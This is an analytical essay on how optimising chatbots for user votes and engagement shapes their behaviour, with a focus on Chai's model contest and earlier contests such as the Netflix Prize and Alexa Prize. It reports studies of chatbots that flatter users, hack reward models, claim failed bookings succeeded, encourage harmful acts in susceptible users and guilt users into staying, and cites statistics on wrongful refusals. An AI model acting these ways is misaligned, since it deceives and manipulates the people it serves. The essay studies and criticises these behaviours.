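Tuning for voters may be a bigger problem on Chai than on Arena. Most of Arena's leading models come from large laboratories, which also have paying customers to satisfy and other tests to pass, so Meta, for example, could release a version that ranked lower. A developer who enters Chai's contest may have no other users and no other measure of success, and therefore no reason to build what people want outside the contest.

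Some of Arena's weaknesses matter less in role-play, where bullet points would be out of place and invented dialogue is not an error. These weaknesses matter more when a user asks the same companion about medication or a legal problem, because Arena's voters missed mistakes even when comparing two answers side by side.

The largest difference between Arena and Chai is how long people use the models. Arena's early voters usually judged one answer to one question, and an expert could check their verdict with a search engine. Chai's users have much longer conversations, and many come back for months. This makes them better judges in one way, because they know the model far better than an Arena visitor does. But a vote on Chai still compares two replies at one moment. An expert could not tell from those replies which model would leave the user lonelier after six months, and a user who has become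 attached to a companion may not be able to tell either.

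## What chatbots learn when optimised for engagement

Chai has published very little about how its highest-scoring models behave. One of the few specific examples is Beauchamp's remark that users find a model funnier when it swears. He also told Latent Space that users love it when the AI compliments them, and that a compliment is much easier to get from an AI than from a human. Most other evidence comes from companies and researchers who trained their own chatbots on the reactions of real or simulated users.

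### Praise and agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that did well with users in tests. The updated model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this kind of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce high-scoring replies. OpenAI believes that the ratings, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone.

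Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

A contest that ranked models by the same ratings would probably have promoted the same model, perhaps without any expert testers to object. But OpenAI gave no figures and had made several changes at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI first explained, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had concentrated on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes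 Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI still finds the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Meta found a similar bias in its own users' ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was often thanking them or wishing them good night, so a reward model trained on these ratings learned to favour flattery. Users also tended to rate the answer that followed a clarifying question but not the question itself, so the reward model preferred long answers to clarifying questions.

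Meta decided that such ratings were unsuitable for training the chatbot directly, and used them only to help choose training examples. It relied mainly on paid annotators to compare pairs of replies. Beauchamp wants users to replace this kind of worker. Chai's pairwise votes should suffer less from this bias, since both replies come at the same point in the conversation. They would still favour flattery if users preferred the more flattering reply.

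### Fifteen versions of Meta's chatbot

Meta's work is the most detailed public record of a company repeatedly optimising a social chatbot for engagement. Meta built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, and launched the product publicly in July 2024. For each version, the team trained reward models on annotators' choices, then trained the chatbot to write replies that those models scored highly. It tested the results on real users in week-long A/B tests, usually with 10% of users in each group.

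Nie and colleagues report two measures. "Breadth" is the share of periods in the test week during which the average user was active. The largest reported gain in breadth was 8.8%. If the periods are days and the average user was active on two of the seven, that gain would raise the average to about 2.2 days. "Depth" is the average amount of engagement among active users, though they don't specify whether they counted messages, minutes or something else. The largest gain in depth was 19.4%. Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved both measures.

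Depth can rise without anyone chatting more. If one user sends ten messages and another sends two, the average is six. If the second user leaves, the average among active users becomes ten. A contest ranked on depth alone could therefore reward a model for driving away casual users. Meta's best versions also improved breadth, so this effect doesn't explain their gains in depth.

Many of the changes in the chatbot's behaviour were improvements. On test prompts taken from real users, the share of harmless requests it wrongly refused fell from over 20% to under 5%. Preachy replies fell from about 25% to under 18%. In chats where testers mildly provoked the characters, violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. They fell less on a broader set of conversations, from about 27% to 16%.

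Results like these are a challenge for critics of engagement metrics, because a chatbot that lectures people or forgets its character is both worse and less engaging. But Meta also worked on these problems directly, by having annotators flag wrongful refusals and failures to follow instructions, and rewrite bad replies. The results therefore show that a company can raise engagement while fixing such faults, but they don't show that optimising for engagement alone would have fixed them.

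General ability declined. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta had started from. On a programming test, it scored 66.6%, compared with Llama's 86.0%. Its instruction-following score reportedly rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, but remained slightly below Llama's 87.5%. This decline may be acceptable in a companion chatbot, but less so if people also ask it for help with homework.

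The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the measure doesn't distinguish between encouraging someone who is nervous about an exam and encouraging someone who plans to stop taking their medication.

#### The failure of version 12

Version 12 had disappointing results in its A/B test with real users, where breadth rose by just 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. The reward-model prediction based on user traffic had been that it would beat the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65%. A second prediction, based on conversations inside the company, was only 43.7%.

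Meta concluded that the chatbot had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern across many training methods, with the score continuing to rise while quality levels off and then falls. Meta now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. A 65% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 108 Elo points, and version 12 was predicted to lead by about 153.

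Version 12 also used far more emojis, and Meta responded by changing its training data and its instructions to annotators. But emojis alone can't explain the failure, because their use had already surged in version 11, which raised depth by 18.2%.

Training on users' votes can reinforce a habit that nobody meant to vote for. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that a pairwise comparison records which reply someone preferred but not why. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a model whose helpful replies constantly mention "AI" and whose poor replies don't. People choose the helpful replies, so training on their choices makes the model mention AI even more. Similarly, if a developer's funniest training dialogues also contain the most possessive characters, votes for the humour will reinforce the possessiveness.

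Removing the reward for a habit may not stop a chatbot from developing it. In one experiment, Meta deleted all emojis from the text given to the reward model, so emojis could no longer affect the score. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 emojis to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Meta's 65% limit applies to a reward model's predictions, not to real votes. An entry that won 70% of the votes on Chai would have pleased real users, at least when they voted. But Chai also uses a reward model to choose among candidate replies, and that model could make the same kind of mistake as Meta's.

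Nie and colleagues say the characters are meant to support users' wellbeing, among other things. But they report results on engagement, ability, style and how well the characters followed instructions. They don't report whether anyone became less lonely, slept worse or saw friends less often.

### Invented facts and exaggerated claims

Users can see flattery and emojis but may not recognise a false claim. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win an audience's approval would make it less truthful. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B (about 8 billion parameters each), write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

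GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 people with short biographies, some of them film characters. The model being trained wrote competing versions of each message, the audience chose between them, and the model trained on the winner. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for each task.

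These results are for the variant with comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| What GPT-4o looked for | Model | Gain in win rate | Rate before training | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 3.0 | 26.7% | 29.9% |
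| | Llama | 4.9 | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Unsupported numbers in campaign statements | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Unsupported numbers in social media posts | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in social media posts | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The unwanted content increased in nine of the ten cases. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where unsupported numbers became less common even though the audience liked the posts more.

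Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49. That is too large to be luck. But when Qwen trained without the comments, the share of its sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. El and Zou report this as a 57% increase, but the number of misleading pitches only rose from about 9 to 15, which could easily be chance. Qwen's win rate rose by only 0.08 points, so the extra deception brought almost no extra sales.

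The abstract also combines results from different cases. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales, from Llama trained without comments, with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama trained with them. Training without comments raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

El and Zou also define disinformation narrowly. GPT-4o checked only whether a message contained numbers that weren't in the source, so a false statement without a number would have passed. In one example, an article about a bombing in Pakistan reported at least 78 deaths and the trained model's post reported 80.

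El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Relative to the starting rates, misleading pitches rose by 18% on average and populist language by 19%. Unsupported numbers in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%. The evidence is therefore more consistent for exaggeration and populism than for the other behaviours.

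El and Zou also tested whether real people shared the simulated audience's preferences by showing 38 participants pairs of sales pitches from Llama before and after training. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. El and Zou treated these choices as independent, although each person made about 25 of them, so the margin of error is wider than they calculated. The participants also saw only the pitches, so they had no way to know if a silicone case mentioned in one was made up, whereas a real buyer might find out when the parcel arrived.

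*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) similarly reports that training models purely to persuade produced misaligned behaviour nobody asked for, and that suitable safeguards reduced it.

### Finding the users who are easiest to influence

An average can hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a small and now long outdated model, on ratings from simulated users. They cite Chai's 2023 experiments as an example of companies already optimising for real users' responses.

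In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to take drugs, steal or become violent, and rated it highly if it supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage these acts. In another setting, a chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, which users couldn't see. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model had already undergone safety training.

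The therapy result was partly due to the researchers designing the simulated users to reward bad advice. They then made the test more realistic by giving only 2% of the users this weakness. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details about their character and past behaviour, and encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. The experiment didn't measure how many real people would reward such encouragement, but it suggests that a chatbot can learn to find them through training even if they are rare.

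A contest would reward this behaviour more if it measured chat length than if it counted votes, because a few very heavy users can raise the average chat length, while votes limit any one user's influence. Suppose a model wins every vote from a susceptible 2% of users and half the votes from everyone else. Its overall win rate rises by one percentage point, or about seven Elo points, which is within the margin of error for 5,000 votes. Now suppose that users normally chat for an hour a day, and the model gets the same 2% to chat for five. Average chat length rises by 8%, slightly more than Chai gained by doubling its candidate replies from four to eight.

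Preventing the behaviour proved difficult. The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but harmful advice fell only slightly. The models nevertheless scored better on standard safety tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This often helped, but in the booking case the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

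The same behaviours appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they weren't unique to Llama. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that including real users would have been costly and ethically difficult.

### Keeping users who say goodbye

Some companion apps already try to stop people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six of them by having GPT-4o chat with each app's characters. After four exchanges GPT-4o said goodbye, and the researchers counted the character's reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the character physically holding the user back.

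| App | Manipulative replies, out of 200 goodbyes |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

De Freitas and colleagues' average of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to respond this way. But the test measured only what the characters wrote, not how they had learned to write it. The characters' clinginess could come from romance fiction in a model's training data or from users' instructions, as well as from optimisation for engagement.

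Chai had the lowest rate of the five other apps, despite its contest. Its rate was 13.5% of 200 goodbyes, with a margin of error of about five points either way, so the difference between it and Character.ai is probably not luck. This is evidence against the idea that such a contest inevitably fills an app with clingy companions, but it is weak because the apps differ in many other ways and the researchers didn't establish whether the Chai characters they reached ran on a model entered in the contest. They also chose popular characters on some of the apps but reached Chai's through a programming interface.

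The researchers then tested whether these tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The companion gave a randomly chosen type of reply, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and a reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

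| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Asks why the user is leaving so soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

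People resented the companion that grabbed them or claimed to need them, so those tactics could drive users away. But the hint about one more thing was the most effective tactic, and it didn't make people any more likely to say they would leave. If people act as they said they would, retention tests would catch the cruder forms of manipulation but miss the most effective one.

Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the hint were more curious than those who received a neutral goodbye, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more. In a sample of 250 conversations that had continued in the first experiment, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. Many kept replying out of politeness, and some reassured the companion or offered to come back later.

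The hint added 82 seconds, which is large compared with a normal goodbye but only about 1.5% of the 90 minutes that Beauchamp gave as a typical Chai session. Many people also leave without saying goodbye. In the three sets of conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, between 12% and 23% contained a goodbye, though in some sets more than half of the longest chats did. If half of users say goodbye, the tactic adds less than 1% to average chat length, too little for Chai's 2023 tests to detect reliably. A contest ranked on chat length would therefore reward this tactic much less than a general improvement in the conversation. A companion that behaved this way throughout the chat could gain more, but the experiments didn't test that.

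### Whether longer use helps people

Beauchamp believes time with an AI companion is better for people than time on social media. He told Latent Space that someone who scrolls through TikTok for 40 minutes feels lazy and regrets the wasted time, while someone chatting with an AI feels like a participant and doesn't regret it. He also said users with depression or eating disorders report that the AI helps them.

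Such reports deserve some weight, but Chai hears most from people who like the app enough to keep using it. The lack of regret could also be a problem, because regret is one reason people put their phones down. A product that removes it may be harder to stop using, whether or not it benefits them.

There is better evidence that companions can help in moderation. In earlier work, De Freitas and other colleagues found that companions reduce loneliness, apparently because users feel heard. In one dataset from that research, 314 people chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. The researchers set that time limit, which is a sixth of the 90-minute session length Beauchamp described. The study didn't test whether 90 minutes helps more than 15, so it supports offering people a companion but not ranking companions by how long people stay.

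Engagement figures can't show whether users benefit from the extra time they spend chatting. To find out, a platform would have to randomly assign people to different models and measure something outside the chat, such as sleep or contact with friends. Neither Meta nor OpenAI reported such a comparison for the chatbots they optimised.

### From training to a contest

None of these studies isolates the effect of opening a platform to outside developers. OpenAI and Meta ran no contest when they found that user ratings favour flattery. In El and Zou's experiments, each model competed during training only against its own drafts, and Williams and colleagues trained one model at a time. The studies show that optimising for approval or engagement can produce bad behaviour inside a single organisation, but not whether competition among outside developers makes it more common.

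The evidence also varies by behaviour. OpenAI and Meta observed that ratings from real users pushed models towards flattery, and real people stayed longer after a chatbot's manipulative goodbye. Almost all the evidence that models learn to invent facts or single out vulnerable users comes from simulated audiences.

A contest may produce these behaviours more slowly than direct training, because an entrant who receives only a score gets one number per submission. But Chai's early entrants could also download ratings and the conversations behind them. An entrant could use these to train a model directly on users' approval, much as OpenAI did, but without OpenAI's other reward signals or expert testers.

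## What earlier contests with real users selected for

Companies and researchers ran contests on user data long before anyone built a marketplace for chatbots. In four of them, held between 2006 and 2018, outside teams competed to predict film ratings, recommend news articles or hold a conversation. Although the technology is out of date and the chatbots were far weaker than today's, the contests still show how entrants respond to a score and what organisers do when a high score doesn't give them what they wanted.

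### Predicting film ratings for Netflix

In 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD-by-mail business, offered $1 million to any team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Entrants received about 100 million past ratings of one to five stars, which 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. They had to predict another 2.8 million ratings that Netflix had held back. The contest measured accuracy by the root mean squared error:

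error = √(average of (predicted stars − actual stars)²)

Squaring makes large misses count for more. Three predictions that miss by 0, 1 and 2 stars have an average miss of 1 but an error of √(5/3), or about 1.29. A team needed an error of 0.8563 to qualify for the prize, which implies about 0.951 for Cinematch.

Netflix used half of the held-back ratings to score entries on a public leaderboard and the other half to decide the prize. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* reports that only Netflix knew the scores on the second half. This protected the contest from a problem on Chai and Arena, where an entrant can submit many versions and keep the one that scored best by luck.

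Teams won by combining models. According to *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), an account from inside Netflix, the team that led after the first year spent more than 2,000 hours combining 107 algorithms and improved on Netflix's Cinematch by 8.43%. Its best algorithm alone would have given an improvement of about 6.3%, and a weighted average of its best two about 7.5%. The other 105 algorithms added only about one percentage point.

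The eventual winner, in 2009, was a merger of three teams that reached 10.06%. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, explain that they had stopped trying to make each model as accurate as possible. Suppose a customer gave a film four stars. If one model predicts 3.5 and another 4.5, each misses by half a star, but their average is exactly right. A model can therefore help a blend if its mistakes differ from the others', even if it makes more of them. The team trained some models past their most accurate point because the blend kept improving. (Chai's blends work differently, since a single model writes each reply.)

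Netflix never deployed the final blend, although the teams had spent two years on the last point and a half of improvement. The company had already put the two best algorithms from the first year into use, after adapting them to handle more than 5 billion ratings and to take in new ones. When it tested some of the later methods, the extra accuracy didn't seem worth the engineering work. Amatriain adds that inconsistency in people's ratings limits how accurate any prediction can be, and that this limit was fairly close to the prize threshold.

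By then Netflix also cared less about predicting star ratings. Customers had begun streaming films, so the company could see what they watched. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes how Netflix came to judge its algorithms with A/B tests, which usually lasted two to six months and measured viewing time and cancellations. Netflix later replaced star ratings with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*.

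Stored data could not have replaced those tests. If a new algorithm recommends a documentary that the old one never showed, there is no record of whether people would have watched it. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt still used stored data to decide which ideas to test, but found that it predicted live test results less well than they would have liked.

They also found that their own judgment was poor, as Beauchamp did at Chai. Of two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*, people tend to think the one with the original British series is better, but the other did better with members. This supports testing on real users, but the choice of measure matters. Netflix often found changes that made people use one part of the service more without increasing their total viewing, sometimes because they watched less from other parts. Fewer changes raised total viewing, and fewer still raised retention.

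The contest did help other companies. Tom Conrad, the technology chief of an internet radio company, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* that his firm had adopted some of the contestants' ideas. Netflix announced a second contest, but privacy problems ended it, according to SlashFilm's *What Happened To Netflix's Recommendation Engine Improvements?*

### Competing for clicks on news sites

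NewsREEL was a contest in which research teams' algorithms recommended articles to real readers. The company plista, which supplied recommendations to online publishers, let the teams take over this job for some of its customers. A team's algorithm had to provide a list of related articles as soon as a reader needed one. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2015) describes four two-week scoring periods in which the organisers compared each algorithm's click-through rate (the share of recommendations that readers clicked) with that of a simple baseline.

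*Personalized News Recommendation* (2021) reports that the 2017 contest had 87 registered participants and that only two systems exceeded a click-through rate of 2%. Telling good systems apart is slow at rates this low, because each system would need about 36,000 recommendations to distinguish a true rate of 2% from one of 1.8% at the usual 95% level.

The winning rates don't show how the leading systems got their clicks. A click shows that a headline attracted someone, but not whether the article was worth reading. An algorithm that picked misleading headlines could score as well as one that matched articles to readers' interests. A visit of a few seconds would also count as much as one of ten minutes.

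NewsREEL is now obsolete, according to *News Recommender System* (2020). Some later work, such as *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), uses broader measures than click-through rates alone. Research in the field has also been hard to apply. Higley, Burke and colleagues built a live news service for experiments and found surprising gaps in the research on features common in commercial products, as they report in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025).

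### Volunteers and paid raters in ConvAI2

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 chatbot contest that had 23 entrants and tried three ways of scoring them. Each bot received a short persona, such as an artist with four children, and had to get to know a stranger.

The first round used automatic tests on stored conversations. One of them, the F1 score, measured how many words a bot's reply shared with a real person's reply. The organisers found that a bot that always gave the nonsense answer "i am you to do and your is like" scored 19.6, just ahead of the best entrant's 19.5, because the words in it are very common.

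The organisers then let volunteers chat with the best bots on Facebook Messenger and Telegram. They had expected this to resemble real use, but many of the conversations were senseless, offensive or unrelated to the task. One person mostly typed "bye" over and over and gave the bot five out of five, while a sensible conversation about dogs and ice hockey got four. The organisers had no systematic way to remove the bad conversations, so they discounted all the volunteers' ratings.

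Careless votes would do less damage in a contest like Chai's, where users choose between two replies. If 30% of voters pick at random, a model that the rest prefer 60% of the time will still win 57% of the votes. The ranking stays the same, though it takes more votes to establish. Organised cheating is harder to deal with than random voting, and it can change the ranking.

Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk chose the winner by holding 100 short conversations with each of six bots and rating how much they enjoyed them, from one to four. A team called Lost in Conversation won with 3.11, compared with 3.48 for human partners. Hugging Face's team, which had come first on every automatic test, scored 2.68. Its bot opened a reply with a question word 107 times in its 100 conversations, compared with 12 times for people. The organisers tentatively concluded that it asked too many questions.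 Questions prompt replies, so the same habit might have helped in a contest scored on chat length.

Paying raters solved the spam problem but may have hidden how repetitive the winning model was. Conversations lasted only four to six turns each, and 14% of the winner's replies were repeats, compared with 3% of Hugging Face's. Dinan and colleagues thought that the repetition probably didn't affect the ratings because the conversations were so short, but that regular users might tire of it.

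### Amazon's Alexa Prize

Amazon launched the Alexa Prize in 2016, offering $2.5 million in total to university teams that built chatbots for its voice assistant. The long-term goal was a bot that could hold a coherent, engaging conversation for 20 minutes. Amazon selected 16 teams for the first contest, and 15 of them released bots to the public in May 2017. According to *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018), a customer who said "Alexa, let's chat" reached one of the bots without being told which. Afterwards, Alexa asked the customer to rate, from one to five stars, how they felt about speaking with that bot again.

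At first, bots with higher ratings received more customers. During the semifinals, each bot received an equal share to make the comparison fair. Two of the three finalists qualified on customers' ratings. Amazon chose the third after considering ratings from more than 1,000 of its employees, other measurements and the teams' research papers.

By the end of the 2017 semifinals, the average rating was 2.87 and the median conversation lasted 1 minute 35 seconds. For the 2018 contest, Amazon gave the eight teams a shared toolkit. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the average rating reached 3.61 that year and the median conversation 2 minutes 18 seconds. Customers' expectations had changed as the bots improved, which made ratings from different years hard to compare, so Amazon also sent a few of the 2018 customers to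 the 2017 winner, whose information had been updated. All three 2018 finalists got higher ratings than the 2017 winner.

#### What raised the ratings

Some of the 2017 teams used customers' ratings to train the part of their systems that chose between candidate replies. Chai later did something similar with its reward models. Good methods for choosing replies raised ratings and lengthened conversations, but Amazon found that the largest gains for the least effort came from how a bot presented itself and handled the conversation. Teams that concentrated on the science and neglected this weren't among the top performers.

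Teams also added games and quizzes to increase their ratings and chat length, which made conversations suddenly longer at the end of the 2017 semifinals and again in late September. Amazon told them to remove the games both times, and banned games in 2018. This is the clearest case in the four contests of entrants raising a live user metric in a way the organiser rejected. The games weren't necessarily bad for customers, who were apparently happy to play them. Amazon wanted progress in open conversation, but someone who thinks users should decide could argue that it was wrong to interfere.

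#### Whether the ratings measured quality

The employees ranked the 2017 bots almost exactly as the public did, with a correlation of 0.93, though their ratings were 20% lower. This is good evidence that the ratings weren't random, but it doesn't show that they measured anything beyond a pleasant chat, because the employees were also rating their own conversations for how coherent and engaging they were.

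Ram and colleagues also compared the ratings with a combination of measures, including errors, variety of topics and chat length, and found a correlation of 0.66. This comparison is partly circular, because some of the measures were themselves ratings, from frequent users and from people Amazon had asked to judge how engaging the bots were.

Amazon's figures for mistakes are less clear. Ram and colleagues report that between 21% and 29% of replies were wrong, irrelevant or inappropriate during the 2017 semifinals, while Khatri and colleagues put the rate at 13% at a comparable time that year. Teams reduced mistakes during the 2018 contest, but the size of the improvement from 2017 to 2018 depends on which 2017 figure is right.

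### Harmful replies

In December 2018 Reuters reported that one of the contest's bots had told a customer in 2017, "Kill your foster parents" (Dastin, 2018). The bot was quoting a Reddit post without its context. The customer wrote a review calling it "a whole new level of creepy". Other bots talked about sex acts. A team from Heriot-Watt University found that its bot became nasty after training on Reddit comments. The students added safeguards, but the bot still read a customer the Wikipedia entry on masturbation.

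In 2017 Amazon monitored the bots for offensive language, mainly with a list of banned words, and took offending bots offline for at least six hours. For 2018 it built a classifier, trained on 20 million internet comments, and offered it to the teams. The classifier was right on 96% of a test set of 6,000 remarks, compared with about 81% for a list of banned words. It could also catch remarks that contained no offensive words, such as one telling the listener that Santa Claus is a lie.

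Amazon declined to discuss the individual cases but told Reuters that such incidents were "quite rare", which could well be true. The three 2018 finalists had 1.7 million conversations between August and November. If each contained about 15 replies, the bots gave around 25 million replies in total, and even one terrible reply in a million would have produced 25. Vice quoted an Amazon spokesperson who said that bots trained on internet data might "accidentally ingest" unsuitable material. Amazon scanned transcripts and shut down offending bots until the teams had fixed them. Its head scientist for Alexa, Rohit Prasad, admitted that "we are mostly reacting at this stage".

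The harmful replies appear to have come from the material that the bots copied, not from competition for ratings, since no team would have gained stars by telling people to kill their relatives. But the average rating did little to prevent such replies. If a bot has 10,000 ratings averaging 3.5, changing one of them to a single star lowers the average by about 0.0003, which is too little to reveal the problem to anyone looking only at averages.

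Outside developers also created a security risk. In July 2018, according to Dastin's sources, a hacker in China compromised a student team's bot and obtained a digital key that could have unlocked transcripts of its conversations, which didn't include customers' names. Amazon disabled the bot and made the students rebuild it. The company said the incident hadn't affected its internal systems or any data that could identify customers.

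### The closest match to today's marketplaces

The contests differed in who could enter, where the score came from and what it measured.

| Contest | Entrants | Source of the score | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | Thousands of teams | Stored ratings | Accuracy of predicted stars |
| NewsREEL | 87 registered in 2017 | Live readers | Clicks |
| ConvAI2 | 23 teams | Stored conversations, then paid raters | Automatic tests, then enjoyment |
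| Alexa Prize | 15 university teams in 2017, 8 in 2018 | Live customers, then judges in the final | Star ratings |

The Alexa Prize is the earlier contest most like Chai's. In both, outside developers supplied chatbots, the platform served them to its own users without naming the developer, and feedback helped decide which ones succeeded. But Amazon knew who its entrants were, and in 2017 a faculty member had to approve each bot and Amazon had to certify it before the public could use it, whereas Chai lets anyone submit a model. The Alexa teams also had reasons to care about more than ratings, since they were publishing research and judges decided the final.

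The other big difference is how long people used the bots. Half of the Alexa conversations in 2018 ended within little more than two minutes, while Beauchamp described a typical Chai session as lasting 90 minutes. People have little chance to become attached to a bot in two minutes, so the Alexa Prize can't show whether ratings favour companions that encourage dependence.

An experiment by one team, Iris, suggests that new and returning users can want different things. Iris tried suggesting topics to suit each user. Returning users gave the personalised bot an average of 4.02 stars and the ordinary one 2.80, while new users gave them 3.22 and 3.65. Most of the ratings came from new users, so the personalised bot had the lower overall average, 3.33 compared with 3.46. A contest ranked by that average would have rejected the version that returning users rated higher, though this result is tentative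 because the ordinary bot had only 52 ratings from returning users.

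## What stores that rank and pay outside developers have produced

Online stores have ranked outside developers' products by use and ratings for much longer than any chatbot contest has run. Chai decides which models voters see in its contest, so a new model can get a trial without already being popular. Stores, however, often list the most popular products first, so a product near the top gains users partly because of its position. Few studies separate the effects of ranking and pay from what people would have chosen anyway, which makes those effects hard to judge.

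### Mobile app stores

Chaudhari and Byers (2017) studied Amazon's Free App of the Day programme, which used daily free promotions to make apps more visible. Downloads surged during a promotion and the average app's sales rank improved, but the rank fell back to where it started within a few months. This suggests that a high position alone is not enough to keep an app popular. However, a short promotion is a poor guide to the effect of months at the top of a chart, and this one also changed the app's price.

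The promotions also lowered apps' star ratings for a short time, probably because they attracted people who would never have paid for the app and who liked it less. Ratings therefore depend on who uses a product as well as how good it is. On Chai, a model that does well with voters in the experimental mode could do worse once it becomes everyone's default.

A store could measure the effect of position directly with an A/B test that showed users the same chart in slightly different orders. If an app got more downloads in third place than in sixth, its position would be the cause.

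#### Buying downloads and reviews

Where downloads count towards rank, a developer can pay people to install an app, a practice Apple prohibits. *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store* (2020) reports that apps in such campaigns tended to gain installs and appear in Google Play's top charts, and that some went on to attract investors. The campaigns may not have caused these results, because developers who pay for installs may also advertise in other ways. The researchers add that some developers may buy these installs unknowingly, because a marketing firm can charge for ordinary advertising and deliver cheap paid installs instead.

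Apple seems to have changed its ranking rule in 2013 to make this kind of manipulation harder. MacRumors' *Apple Implementing Changes to App Store Rankings to Promote Better App Discovery* (2013) cites an analysis by Fiksu, an app marketing company, which found that from late July, apps with four or more stars rose in the charts without a matching rise in downloads, while poorly rated apps fell. If Fiksu was right, a store can use ratings to reward apps that people like after trying them.

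The change also makes it possible to separate the effect of rank on downloads from demand, because the new rule moved some apps up although their downloads had not risen. If those apps then gained more downloads than similar apps that the rule had left in place, the difference would be that effect.

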